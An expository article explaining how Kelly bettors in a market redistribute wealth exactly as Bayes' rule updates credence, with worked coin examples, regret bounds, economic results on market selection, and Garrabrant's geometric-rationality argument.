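# Bayesian Updating as a Market of Kelly-Betting Hypotheses

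## How Kelly bets redistribute wealth by Bayes' rule

Suppose each hypothesis about a series of events is a gambler with some money who sizes every bet by a formula called the Kelly rule. The payoffs then move money between the gamblers exactly as Bayes' rule moves belief between the hypotheses, and the market price of a bet on any outcome equals the probability a Bayesian would give it.

Bayes' rule comes from probability theory and concerns the revision of beliefs. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A hypothesis, in the sense used here, is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible outcome of the next observation ("this coin lands heads 80% of the time" is one). Someone who is unsure which hypothesis is right spreads credence over several. The credence in a hypothesis before an observation is its prior, the credence afterwards is its posterior, and Bayes'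 rule connects them:

posterior = prior × (probability the hypothesis gave to what happened) ÷ (average probability that all the hypotheses gave to it, weighted by their priors)

The weighted average in the denominator is also the probability that a Bayesian with those credences should have assigned to the outcome beforehand. A hypothesis gains credence if it gave the outcome a higher probability than this average and loses credence if it gave a lower one.

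The basic bet is a contract that pays 1 if a stated outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. Economists call it an Arrow security, and prediction markets sell such contracts on elections and sports. Buying a contract at 0.40 is the same bet as taking odds of 3 to 2, and the contract looks cheap to anyone who thinks the outcome has more than a 40% chance. The Kelly rule gives the number of contracts such a person should buy.

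### The Kelly rule

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while the bookmakers are still taking bets. With a perfect wire, the gambler should bet everything on each game, and at even money the capital doubles every time. If the wire sometimes garbles a result, betting everything still maximizes expected capital, but a single error wipes the gambler out, so the gambler is certain to go broke eventually. Kelly instead had the gambler bet a fixed fraction of capital, and chose the fraction with the highest long-run growth rate.

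Maximizing that growth rate is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth at every bet. Kelly made no claim here about how much satisfaction people get from money. Wealth multiplies from one bet to the next, so its logarithm adds up, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. In an endless game the gambler who uses this fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who uses any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. (Kelly left open how the rule fares against strategies that change over time.)

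The rule takes its simplest form when the bettor can buy contracts on every possible outcome and the prices sum to 1. One contract of each kind then costs 1 and pays 1 for certain, which is no different from holding cash. So there is no harm in assuming that the bettor spends everything. Let the bettor have wealth w, give outcome x the probability p(x), and spend a fraction a(x) of wealth on it at price q(x). If x occurs, the bettor ends with w × a(x)/q(x). The expected log wealth is therefore

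log w + Σ p(x) log a(x) − Σ p(x) log q(x)

Prices appear only in the last term, which the bettor's choice of a(x) cannot affect. In the middle term, the marginal gain from spending on x is p(x)/a(x). At the best allocation this gain must be the same for every outcome, since otherwise the bettor could do better by moving a little money from one outcome to another. Because the probabilities and the fractions both sum to 1, a(x) must equal p(x). The bettor therefore spends a share p(x) of wealth on each outcome x, whatever the prices are. As Kelly wrote, the gambler "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!"

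Gamblers usually see the rule in a form that depends on the price. If you think an outcome has probability p and a contract on it costs q, with p larger than q, you stake (p − q)/(1 − q) of your wealth on it. The two forms give the same position. For example, a bettor who gives heads a probability of 0.8 when a heads contract costs 0.5 spends 80% of their wealth on heads and 20% on tails. Per unit of wealth, this buys 1.6 heads contracts and 0.4 tails contracts. The 0.4 tails contracts and 0.4 of the heads contracts together pay 0.4 whichever side lands, so they are equivalent to cash. The other 1.2 heads contracts cost 0.6, which equals (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5). If p is below q, the bettor stakes (q − p)/q of their wealth on the outcome not happening.

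*A resource theory of gambling* (2025) gives a recent statement of the payoff: each round multiplies the bettor's wealth by the share placed on the winning outcome, divided by that outcome's price, which is the probability implied by the odds. If a Kelly bettor's probabilities are correct, the expected log of that multiplier is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the prices. This is the average log-probability lost per observation by predicting with the prices instead of the true probabilities. It is zero when the two match, and the bettor then cannot expect to make money.

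### The market price and the payout

Now let the bettors trade with one another, so that the price comes from their own bets. Bettor i has wealth wᵢ, all the wealth together is 1, and bettor i gives some outcome probability pᵢ. By the stake formula, bettor i wants a net holding of

wᵢ(pᵢ − q) ÷ q(1 − q)

contracts, where a negative number means selling. The market clears when these holdings sum to zero. All of them share the factor q(1 − q), so it drops out of the condition and leaves Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − q) = 0, or

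q = Σ wᵢpᵢ

The market price is the average belief, weighted by wealth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove this in two ways and describe their argument as a simpler derivation of a result from Mark Rubinstein's 1970s work on securities markets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, use an economic approach to derive the same average, relying mainly on the fact that a trader with logarithmic utility has demand that rises linearly with belief.

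Bettor i in effect spends wᵢpᵢ on contracts that cost q each and pay 1 if the outcome occurs, so the bettor's new wealth is wᵢ × pᵢ/q if it occurs and wᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − q) if it does not. This matches Bayes' rule, with wᵢ as the prior, pᵢ as the likelihood of the outcome, q as its marginal probability, and the new wealth as the posterior.

| Market | Bayesian reasoning |
|---|---|
| Wealth share before the bet, wᵢ | Prior credence in hypothesis i |
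| Share of wealth spent on the outcome, pᵢ | Probability that hypothesis i gives the outcome |
| Market price, q = Σ wᵢpᵢ | Predictive probability of the outcome |
| Wealth after the payout, wᵢpᵢ/q | Posterior credence in hypothesis i |

The equivalence between wealth shares and posterior probabilities is an identity, so it holds exactly after even a single bet. No bettor has to change their mind, because the price moves when money moves between bettors. A bettor who puts nothing on an outcome that then occurs loses everything and can never recover, just as a hypothesis that gave probability zero to an observed event keeps a posterior of zero.

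### Three hypotheses about a coin

Suppose three hypotheses give heads probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and start with wealth of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The first price is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. The second bettor doesn't trade, because its probability equals the price. The other two each stake 60% of their wealth, or 0.15, the first on tails and the third on heads. If the coin lands heads, 0.15 passes from the first bettor to the third.

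| | Wealth of "0.2" | Wealth of "0.5" | Wealth of "0.8" | Price of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| After one head | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.59 |
| After two heads | 0.034 | 0.424 | 0.542 | 0.653 |

In the second round heads costs 0.59. The middle bettor considers that too expensive and this time joins the first in betting on tails. The middle bettor stakes about 0.076 and the first about 0.066. The coin lands heads again and both lose their stakes to the third bettor, whose wealth rises from 0.4 to about 0.542.

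We can check this against Bayes' rule by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability it assigns to two heads in a row. The products are 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16. They sum to 0.295, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.034, 0.424 and 0.542. The sum is also the product of the two prices, 0.5 × 0.59, because the prices are the Bayesian's successive probabilities of heads.

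### Markets with other kinds of bettor

Not everyone in the market has to follow the Kelly rule for part of the result to survive. Divide one Kelly bettor's new wealth by another's, and the price cancels:

new wᵢ/wₖ = old wᵢ/wₖ × pᵢ/pₖ

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, and it doesn't depend on what anyone else did. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) uses the ratio to work out which of several Kelly bettors ends up with all the money, a question Lawrence Blume and David Easley had studied for asset markets in 1992. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) writes the ratio for any investment rules, replacing pᵢ and pₖ with the share of wealth that each investor puts on the realized outcome.

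For instance, a fourth bettor could join the first round of the coin example with wealth 1, as much as the other three together. This bettor thinks heads has probability 0.7 but recklessly bets 90% of the money on it. Total wealth is now 2, of which 1.4 goes on heads, so the price is 0.7. (A Kelly bettor with the same belief would stake nothing at that price.) After a head, the original three hold about 0.071, 0.357 and 0.286. They are poorer as a group than before, but their holdings are still in the ratio 1 : 5 : 4, as they would be without the fourth bettor. The price, however, no longer equals the 0.5 that the three hypotheses jointly predict. Beygelzimer and colleagues found empirically that wealth among the Kelly bettors in a mixed market still follows Bayes' rule, and the cancellation explains why.

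### How far the market can trail its best bettor

Bayes' rule is the right way to weigh evidence if one of the hypotheses is true and the prior is sensible, but real sequences may fit none of the hypotheses. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore seek a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes. They compare the market with its best participant, which is a harder standard than the average participant used in most "wisdom of crowds" studies.

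The measure is log loss. Each round, a forecaster who gave probability r to what happened loses ln(1/r), and the losses add up over rounds. Write L for the total loss of the market price and Lᵢ for that of bettor i. Regret is the difference L − Lᵢ. The proof takes three steps:

1. Each round multiplies bettor i's wealth by the bettor's probability for what happened, divided by the market's. After any number of rounds, the wealth is wᵢ × exp(L − Lᵢ), where wᵢ is the starting share.
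2. The bettors only pass money among themselves, so nobody can hold more than the total, which is 1.
3. Hence wᵢ × exp(L − Lᵢ) ≤ 1, and taking logarithms gives L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

With 100 bettors who start with equal wealth, the market's total loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most ln 100, about 4.6. This bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so the average gap per round approaches zero as the rounds accumulate. In the coin example, the market's loss on two heads is about 1.22 and the third bettor's is about 0.45. The gap of 0.77 is within the bound of ln 4, about 1.39, and equals the log of the factor by which the third bettor's wealth grew.

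The theorem holds however the outcomes are generated, even if an adversary picks them. It does not guarantee that the best bettor predicts well, and a market of uniformly poor hypotheses will predict poorly. The same bound appears in learning theory. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), the textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, shows that under log loss, a forecaster who mixes N experts with equal weights trails the best of them by at most ln N. The book credits Kelly with noting that sequential gambling is equivalent to forecasting under log loss.

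Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated the market with 100 Kelly bettors, who started with equal wealth and held fixed beliefs, drawn at random between 0 and 1, about an event whose true probability was 0.5. Over 150 rounds the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely. After 15 rounds, in which the event had occurred 10 times, the plot of wealth against belief peaked near 2/3 and closely matched a Beta(11,6) curve, the posterior of a Bayesian who starts with every probability equally credible and then sees 10 successes in 15 trials. The mean of that curve is 11/17, about 0.65, which is roughly what the price should be at that point. The algebra guarantees this match, apart from the unevenness of 100 random beliefs, so the simulation illustrates the result rather than providing further evidence for it.

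### Scoring forecasting models by their bankrolls

If wealth represents credence, a betting contest can test forecasting models. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, February 2026) proposes this test for forecasts that change over time, such as a team's chance of winning during a game. The usual method averages the log loss or the Brier score (the squared error of the probability) over all of a model's forecasts, ignoring their order.

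Beuoy's example has two forecasters, Bob and Alice, who start with $50 each and estimate the home team's chance of winning at the start of each quarter. Bob gives 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and Alice gives 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. The home team wins, and the two have the same average log loss and Brier score. In a Kelly contest, they first trade at 65%, and Bob stakes $21.43 on the home team. When he drops to 50% in the second quarter, his bet and remaining cash are worth about $45. Alice moves to 80% in the third quarter, and Bob follows in the fourth. She finishes with a profit of $9.45.

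When the final result comes in, each position pays out as Bayes' rule prescribes, with the bettor's holdings valued at current market prices as the prior. Before that, the link to Bayes' rule is looser than the paper suggests. Alice would have won her $9.45 whichever team won the game, because she and Bob agree by the last quarter and their bets cancel. She gains because Bob twice moved to the view she already held. A Bayesian choosing between the two models would also consider the probability each gave to the scores at the end of each quarter, which the contest never uses.

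The method still did well in Beuoy's simulations of a volleyball-like game to 100 points. Each simulation compared a correct model of the chance of winning each point with an incorrect one. After one game, the bankroll identified the correct model more often than the averaged scores in 50 of 110 pairings, less often in 46, and equally often in 14. After 50 games, with bankrolls carried over, it did better in 61 pairings, equally well in 47, and worse in 2. It did especially well against needlessly jumpy models. When the incorrect model overreacted to the last ten points, the bankroll identified the correct one in 96% of single games, compared with 73% for log loss and 80% for the Brier score.

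### Conditions

The full equivalence depends on several assumptions, some of them more demanding for human traders than for hypotheses.

For Kelly bets to redistribute wealth by Bayes' rule, the odds must be fair, meaning that the prices of all the contracts sum to 1. If a racetrack takes a cut, a full set of contracts costs more than it pays and can no longer stand in for cash. Kelly solved this case as well. The gambler keeps some cash and bets only on outcomes whose prices look low enough. If one of those outcomes occurs, the gambler's wealth still becomes w × p/q, but if any other outcome occurs, the gambler has only the cash. Suppose heads and tails each cost 0.525. A bettor who assigns heads a probability of 0.5 doesn't bet. After a head, this bettor has 0.66 times the money of an initially equally rich bettor who assigned heads 0.8, whereas Bayes' rule would give a ratio of 0.625.

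Bettors must also be price takers, meaning they ignore the effect of their own trades on the price. This assumption is implausible for someone who owns half the market, like the middle bettor in the coin example. That bettor would do better to trade less and move the price less. If the market is only a way of describing a calculation over hypotheses, we can stipulate that bettors ignore their effect on the price.

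Bettors must put all their wealth back into the next round. Kelly's counterexample is a gambler whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. Regular spending doesn't change wealth shares if everyone spends the same fraction. Easley and colleagues make this point for investors with log utility and a common discount rate.

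A bet on a question that never resolves transfers no money, but partial news about the outcome is enough to change what a bettor's holdings are worth. Suppose traders learn only that the outcome lies in some set E. If they then reprice the contracts by conditioning on E, the holdings of a Kelly bettor who started with wealth w are worth w times the bettor's probability for E, divided by the market's probability for E. This is the same update as if the bet had been on E from the start.

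The price equals the weighted average belief when the bettors are Kelly bettors, and how far it departs from that average otherwise depends on how they bet. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated prices for several other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief. The price may be far from the average with risk-neutral traders, who bet everything they have. A price of 0.33, for example, then marks the 67th percentile of their beliefs. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) therefore treats the weighted average as "a benchmark rather than a universal equilibrium relationship".

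Finally, bettors must not infer anything from the price. People have good reason to, since the price reflects what others know. In one online sports forecasting contest cited by Beygelzimer and colleagues, the plain average of all entries beat 99.7% of the participants. Fully rational traders who took this into account would, under the standard no-trade theorems, stop betting against each other, while traders who adjusted their beliefs only partway toward the price would stake a fraction of the Kelly amount. A hypothesis such as "heads 80% of the time" gives the same probability whatever the price, so it meets this condition automatically.

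## Economics: when markets select traders with accurate beliefs

Economists developed a version of this result without the Bayesian algebra. They asked whether competition makes an economy behave as if everyone in it were rational, even if many people are not. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms survive by making profits, however they come to make them. Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in 1953. He argued that firms that happen to act like profit maximizers gain resources and grow while the rest shrink, so economists can assume profit maximization without supposing that managers calculate it. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the same reasoning to the stock market. Traders who forecast better than average would get richer, their forecasts would have more influence on the price, and the price would move closer to the true value.

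Lawrence Blume and David Easley named this the market selection hypothesis and spent some 25 years working out when it is true. Their *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) points out that Alchian had already seen one limit. He compared selection to a race, which somebody wins even if all the runners are slow.

### Rational traders can lose everything

Blume and Easley (1992) gave each trader a savings rule (what fraction of wealth to invest each period) and a portfolio rule (how to split the investment among contracts on all the possible outcomes). Wealth flows to the trader whose rules produce the highest expected growth rate of wealth share. No trader's share can grow faster than that of a trader who saves at the highest rate in the market and splits the investment in proportion to the true probabilities, as a Kelly bettor with correct beliefs would. If only one trader does this, that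 trader eventually owns everything and sets the prices.

The same paper found that markets can drive out rational traders. A trader who maximizes the expected value of a non-logarithmic utility may choose a portfolio that grows more slowly than the Kelly portfolio, and may lose everything to people whose rules no rational trader would adopt. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) points out that, as a result, the traders who end up richest are not necessarily the best predictors if nobody maximizes expected log wealth.

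Bottazzi and Dindo (2013), in *Selection in asset markets*, give an example with two equally likely outcomes. One trader is a Kelly bettor who gives the first outcome a probability of 0.25. The other gives it 0.65, which is closer to the truth, but takes bigger risks than the Kelly rule allows. If both were Kelly bettors, the more accurate one would win. But when the first trader is rich and the price of the first outcome is near 0.25, the second bets about 91% of their wealth on that outcome, which they consider underpriced, and on average loses wealth relative to the first. The second trader gains on average once they are rich and the price is near 0.65. Early luck therefore decides the winner, and in one of two simulated runs the less accurate trader ended up with all the wealth. With a Kelly bettor and a more cautious trader, Bottazzi and Dindo found that each could do better while the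 other was rich, so wealth and prices fluctuated forever.

### What saving and consumption add

The plain betting model doesn't explain why traders want money. In an example from Blume and Easley's handbook chapter *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), traders live forever, get logarithmic utility from consumption, and share a discount factor β. The discount factor is the value a trader puts on utility next period relative to the same utility now, so a patient trader has a β close to 1. These traders care only about consumption, but their best plan is to consume a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each period and place Kelly bets with the rest, splitting it among the contracts in proportion to their beliefs.

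Because everyone saves the same fraction β, wealth shares and prices behave as they do in the plain betting model. Blume and Easley conclude that "the market is a Bayesian learner" and cite their 1993 paper for the fuller account.

Differences in patience break the match. If traders i and j have different discount factors, each round multiplies the ratio of their wealth by

(βᵢ/βⱼ) × (pᵢ/pⱼ)

Bayes' rule contains only the second factor. The first works like a compounding bonus that one hypothesis receives every round, regardless of the evidence.

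In theory, letting traders choose how much to save also removes the difficulty that Blume and Easley found in 1992. Sandroni proved that, when traders can make this choice and have the same discount factor, the accurate ones prosper and the market drives out the inaccurate ones. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to every Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning one in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Trading in a complete market leads to such an allocation. Provided that total consumption stays within fixed bounds, survival then depends only on discount factors and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

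The intuition is that traders trade claims on whole futures. A trader who is sure that a coin is fair considers an endless sequence with 60% heads impossible, so they will sell all their claims to consumption in that future. In a complete market, someone will buy them. If heads does come up 60% of the time, the seller ends with nothing, however risk-averse they were. Bottazzi and Dindo object that this result requires traders to correctly foresee the prices in every possible future, which is a very demanding assumption. In their own model, traders look only one period ahead, and risk attitudes matter a great deal.

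### The survival index

Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in one number:

survival index = ln β − relative entropy between the true probabilities and the trader's beliefs

For log utility, this result follows almost directly from the wealth ratio. After t periods, a trader's wealth is proportional to the product of their starting wealth, βᵗ, and the probability they gave to the whole history. By the law of large numbers, the logarithm of this product, divided by t, approaches the survival index plus a term that is the same for every trader. So any trader whose index is below the market's highest vanishes, which for Blume and Easley means that their consumption falls to zero.

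For other utility functions, the index governs the ratio of two traders' marginal utilities, the value each places on a little more consumption. Suppose this ratio grows without limit. The trader in the denominator can't consume more than the economy's total, so their marginal utility can't fall to zero. The other trader's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which happens only as their consumption approaches zero.

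Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.6.

| Belief | Discount factor | ln β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.040 |

The mistaken but more patient trader wins, and the price of heads converges to 0.5. This happens slowly. With log utility, the gap of 0.011 typically multiplies the wealth ratio by about 3 in 100 periods and by roughly 57,000 in 1,000. The correct trader would need a discount factor above about 0.96 to win.

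The outcome also depends on how often the traders bet. If they made ten independent bets of this kind per period instead of one, the mistaken belief would cost about 0.2 per period, and the correct trader would win easily. A more patient trader can beat a more accurate one only when evidence arrives slowly or errors are small.

### When no trader is right

If traders are equally patient and none has the true probabilities, wealth goes to the one whose beliefs have the lowest relative entropy from the truth. Prices converge to that trader's beliefs and stay wrong. Similarly, a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false becomes certain of the one closest to the truth by the same measure.

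Kelly betting favors the trader whose belief has the lowest relative entropy from the true probability, even if another trader's belief is closer in ordinary distance. Suppose an event has probability 0.9, and two equally rich Kelly bettors give it 0.8 and 0.99. The second is slightly closer, but loses heavily whenever the event fails to happen. The relative entropies from the true probability are 0.037 for the first trader and 0.144 for the second, so the first eventually takes all the money. The market price starts at 0.895, close to the true probability because the two errors nearly cancel, but in the long run it moves to the first trader's 0.8.

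Selection has made this market less accurate. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) list three ways a market can predict well: by balancing traders' beliefs against each other, by selecting the best of them, and by letting traders learn from prices. In this example, the first two conflict. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that, in the standard models, selecting the most accurate trader destroys whatever accuracy came from balancing opposite biases.

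Selection fails in a different way when traders' beliefs are equally accurate. If a coin is fair and two equally patient Kelly bettors assign heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the log of their wealth ratio is a random walk with no drift. Each trader therefore repeatedly comes close to owning all the wealth, and the price of a bet on heads keeps swinging between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Incomplete markets and growing economies

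Markets select traders with accurate beliefs only if there are contracts that let traders bet on their disagreements. Blume and Easley's handbook chapter gives an example without such contracts. Two traders buy the only available asset from a third. The asset doubles their money every period. One buyer knows this, while the other always expects it to triple their money. Both have relative risk aversion of 1/2 (log utility has 1), so each saves more when they expect a higher return. The correct trader saves a quarter of their wealth each period, and the optimist saves three-eighths.

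Both buyers earn the same return, so the correct trader gains nothing from the better forecast. Because the optimist saves more, the correct trader's share of the two buyers' wealth falls from a half to about 1.7% in ten periods. With a contract that paid out only if the asset tripled, the correct trader could have bet against the optimist. Blume and Easley describe a more elaborate version in which adding such contracts reverses the result and the optimist vanishes.

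The example is contrived, as its inventors admit, and it depends on the utility function. Traders with log utility save the same fraction whatever return they expect, so optimism would not have helped. Sandroni likewise notes that even incomplete markets favor log-utility traders with correct beliefs.

Growth can also keep the market from selecting the trader with accurate beliefs. If total consumption grows at rate g forever, and each trader has constant relative risk aversion γ, the survival index gains a term, (1 − γ) × g. A trader with low γ is also more willing to postpone consumption, which is an advantage in a growing economy. With 3% growth per period, a trader who assigns heads a probability of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.6 can defeat an equally patient log-utility trader with correct beliefs, if the mistaken trader's γ is below about 0.33. Kelly bettors have a γ of 1, so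 the extra term is zero and growth doesn't affect which of them survive.

### Traders who learn

The traders above have fixed beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006) also consider traders who learn, and find that, other things equal, markets favor Bayesians whose priors include the truth. Among these, markets favor those with fewer parameters to estimate. Each extra parameter lowers a trader's total log score over t rounds by roughly ½ ln t. The average loss per round is tiny, but the total grows without limit, so the wealth share of the trader with more parameters goes to zero even though both traders learn the truth.

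Easley and colleagues connect this to regret, measured here against the best fixed split of wealth in hindsight. Apart from differences in starting wealth, the ratio between two traders' wealth is the exponential of the difference in their regrets. A trader therefore survives, meaning their wealth share stays above some positive level, only if their regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a fixed amount.

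Computer scientists use a weaker standard. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per round approaches zero on any sequence, and it doesn't need a list of hypotheses that includes the truth. For these bets, the best-known algorithms guarantee total regret of order ln T after T rounds. But a trader who knows the true probabilities of two outcomes has expected regret of about 0.5, and a Bayesian with a finite list that includes the truth stays within a constant of that. After a million rounds, a no-regret learner with regret of ½ ln T has average regret below 0.00001, yet its wealth relative to the Bayesian's has fallen by a factor of about a thousand.

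The Bayesian loses its advantage if none of its hypotheses is true. It then settles on the hypothesis nearest the truth and loses a little every round, so its share of wealth shrinks toward zero against any no-regret learner. How long this takes depends on the size of the error and the competitor's regret. If the best hypothesis is off by 0.01, Easley and colleagues' formulas imply that a Bayesian could keep a large share for roughly 10,000 rounds against a competitor with constant regret, and for tens of millions of rounds against one whose regret grows like √T.

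Small mistakes in updating can also ruin a trader. Easley and colleagues consider a Bayesian whose hypotheses include the true one, but who randomly gives each new observation slightly too much or too little weight relative to the prior. The errors average zero, but their effects don't cancel, because multiplying the weight of old evidence by 1.1 and then by 0.9 leaves 99% of it. With errors of this size, evidence from 1,000 rounds ago typically retains less than 1% of its weight. The trader's beliefs therefore never settle, and the trader loses to anyone who converges on the truth. The theorem covers arbitrarily small errors but gives no time scale. With errors of 1%, evidence takes about 20,000 rounds to fade to a third of its weight. That is long enough for most Bayesians to become nearly certain of the truth, so the losses may be too small to matter in practice.

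Two repairs have been proposed for Bayesian traders. The first adds a small amount, 1/t², to the credence in every hypothesis after each update and then rescales. This keeps discredited hypotheses available in case the true probabilities change to match one of them. With high probability, regret stays constant if the true probabilities don't change, and grows only logarithmically if they change a few times. The second repair is for a trader whose hypotheses don't include the truth. The trader runs a no-regret algorithm alongside the Bayesian one and switches to it permanently if the Bayesian one falls too far behind. The gap required for a switch grows slightly faster than √t, so bad luck rarely triggers one.

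In their simulations, one outcome had probability 0.7. A Bayesian whose closest hypothesis was 0.8 competed with a no-regret learner that had 0.7 among its options. The Bayesian held half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 rounds, but over a million rounds the no-regret learner took nearly all of it. When both had the true hypothesis, the Bayesian won. Two Bayesians coexisted when both had the true hypothesis, one among three hypotheses and the other among four. The first gave it a prior of 1/3 and the second 1/4, so their wealth should settle in the ratio 4:3.

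That ratio follows from a step in one of their proofs. A Bayesian trader always has the same wealth as if they had divided their starting money among their hypotheses in proportion to the prior, then made separate Kelly bets with each share using that hypothesis's probabilities. A Bayesian trader is therefore a small market inside the larger one. In the larger market, the trader's whole method of learning counts as a single hypothesis, and the market can update as a Bayesian would even if none of its traders does. When a Bayesian trader with a bad prior goes broke, the market is updating correctly. If any Kelly bettor in the market learns the truth, the regret bound ensures that the market price becomes accurate too.

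### Luck and concentrated wealth

A common objection is that wealth reflects luck as well as accuracy. Bouchaud (2026) restates it in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, from earlier work with Doyne Farmer. Because gains multiply, a few successful bold bets make some traders extremely rich, which gives the distribution of wealth a very long upper tail. The price then reflects those traders' beliefs instead of the plain average belief, which Bouchaud calls a market failure.

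The Bayesian reading partly answers this. If wealth shares are posteriors, the price should move away from the plain average of traders' beliefs as evidence comes in, because that average gives every trader equal weight forever, like someone who never updates an even prior. Luck distorts the price for a time. In the simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, an early run of successes would have lifted the price well above the event's true probability, while the plain average was close to it. A Bayesian with the same hypotheses would have made the same error, and more data corrected it in both cases.

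*Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) describes an urn that starts with one red and one white ball, where each ball drawn goes back with another of the same color. Some traders, the insiders, can see the urn. The outsiders each have a fixed belief about the chance of red, and together their beliefs cover every value between 0 and 1. Every outsider is wrong, because the chance keeps changing. But after k reds in n draws, the true chance is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is also the prediction of a Bayesian who began with every fixed chance equally credible. As a group, the outsiders therefore know as much as the insiders. They also save more, because their risk aversion is below 1, so the insiders vanish from the market. Wealth collects around the outsiders whose beliefs match the observed frequency of red, and prices still become accurate.

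Bouchaud's objection is stronger in the model it comes from. There the chance of an event depends on the plain average of everyone's beliefs, as the strength of an economy might depend on consumer confidence, so the opinions of poor traders affect the outcome but hardly affect the price. Traders also gradually forget the past, and newcomers with random beliefs replace some of them, so past success is a poor guide to who is right now. Each trader's method is a false hypothesis, and reweighting false hypotheses need not lead to the truth. (Bouchaud presents such models as plausible scenarios, not established facts.)

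The regret bound doesn't help here, since it compares the price with the best single trader, not with the average of all traders. In the fair-coin market with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6, the unweighted average is exactly right, while a price near 0.4 or 0.6 loses about 0.02 per round. A Kelly bettor who believed the unweighted average would gain most of the wealth in that market and correct the price. In Bouchaud's model, this bettor would have to learn the average from another source, such as an opinion survey, because the price reveals only the wealth-weighted average.

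## Garrabrant's argument for dividing resources among hypotheses

Economists asked where wealth goes when many traders bet against one another for a long time. The same arithmetic can guide one person making one bet. Scott Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of eight online essays, argues that such a person should divide their money among the possible outcomes as if each outcome had a rightful owner. (Garrabrant is a mathematician who also led the work on logical induction, a market model of reasoning.)

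The series collects methods that tend to maximize a geometric expectation. To compute one, raise each possible value to the power of its probability and multiply the results:

G[V] = Π V(x)^p(x) = exp(Σ p(x) ln V(x))

An even chance of $50 or $200 has an ordinary expectation of $125 and a geometric expectation of √(50 × 200) = $100. A Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which is equivalent to maximizing its geometric expectation. Garrabrant prefers the geometric description because its answer is in dollars, whereas it is hard to say what a log-dollar is. He suspects that people naturally decide this way and that the people he writes for have argued themselves out of it. He admits that he has no complete theory.

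### Possible selves who own shares of the money

Suppose you have $100 and think a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. Somebody offers even odds on either side. You would maximize your expected wealth by betting all $100 on heads.

Garrabrant imagines two possible future selves, one who sees a coin land heads and one who sees it land tails. They split $100 in proportion to their probabilities, 60% and 40%. Each bets its whole share on the outcome it sees, so $60 goes on heads and $40 on tails. The $40 on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads. This is the Kelly stake at even odds, (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 20% of wealth.

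Garrabrant's argument applies to a single bet because it concerns how the possible selves share the money now. The usual argument for the Kelly rule is about long-run results, so it is little help to a person who expects to bet once.

Both arguments object to concentrating all of a bettor's expected wealth in a few unlikely cases. Someone who bets everything on heads ten times in a row has expected wealth of about $619, but all of it comes from the 0.6% of cases in which every toss lands heads. The bettor has $102,400 in those cases and nothing in the rest, and can't move money from one case to another. A Kelly bettor's expected wealth is only about $148, but they still have $122 after a typical run of six heads and four tails.

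### Marge and the group she copies

Garrabrant next adds two friends. Kelly (a character, not the rule's inventor) has $100 and thinks heads has a 10% chance. Marge has $200, knows what the other two believe, and considers them equally likely to be right, so she gives heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. All three bet by the Kelly rule at even odds against an outsider, and the coin lands heads.

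| | Wealth | Chance of heads | Net bet | Wealth after a head | Next net bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant | $100 | 60% | $20 on heads | $120 | $24 on heads |
| Kelly | $100 | 10% | $80 on tails | $20 | $16 on tails |
| Those two together | $200 | | $60 on tails | $140 | $8 on heads |
| Marge | $200 | 35% | $60 on tails | $140 | $8 on heads |

Marge updates on the result, while Garrabrant and Kelly keep their original probabilities for the coin. Heads was six times as likely on Garrabrant's view as on Kelly's, so she now weights their views 6 to 1. Her new probability of heads is 6/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.1 = 37/70, or about 53%. With $140, she puts $74 on heads and $66 on tails, a net bet of $8 on heads. Garrabrant and Kelly together make the same net bet without updating, because their wealth is now also in the ratio 6 to 1.

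The first round shows where that ratio comes from. Garrabrant and Kelly could have made the same bets by jointly staking $60 on tails, splitting the result equally, and betting $50 with each other at even money. The joint bet changes their total money, while the bet with each other changes each one's share of it by Bayes' rule.

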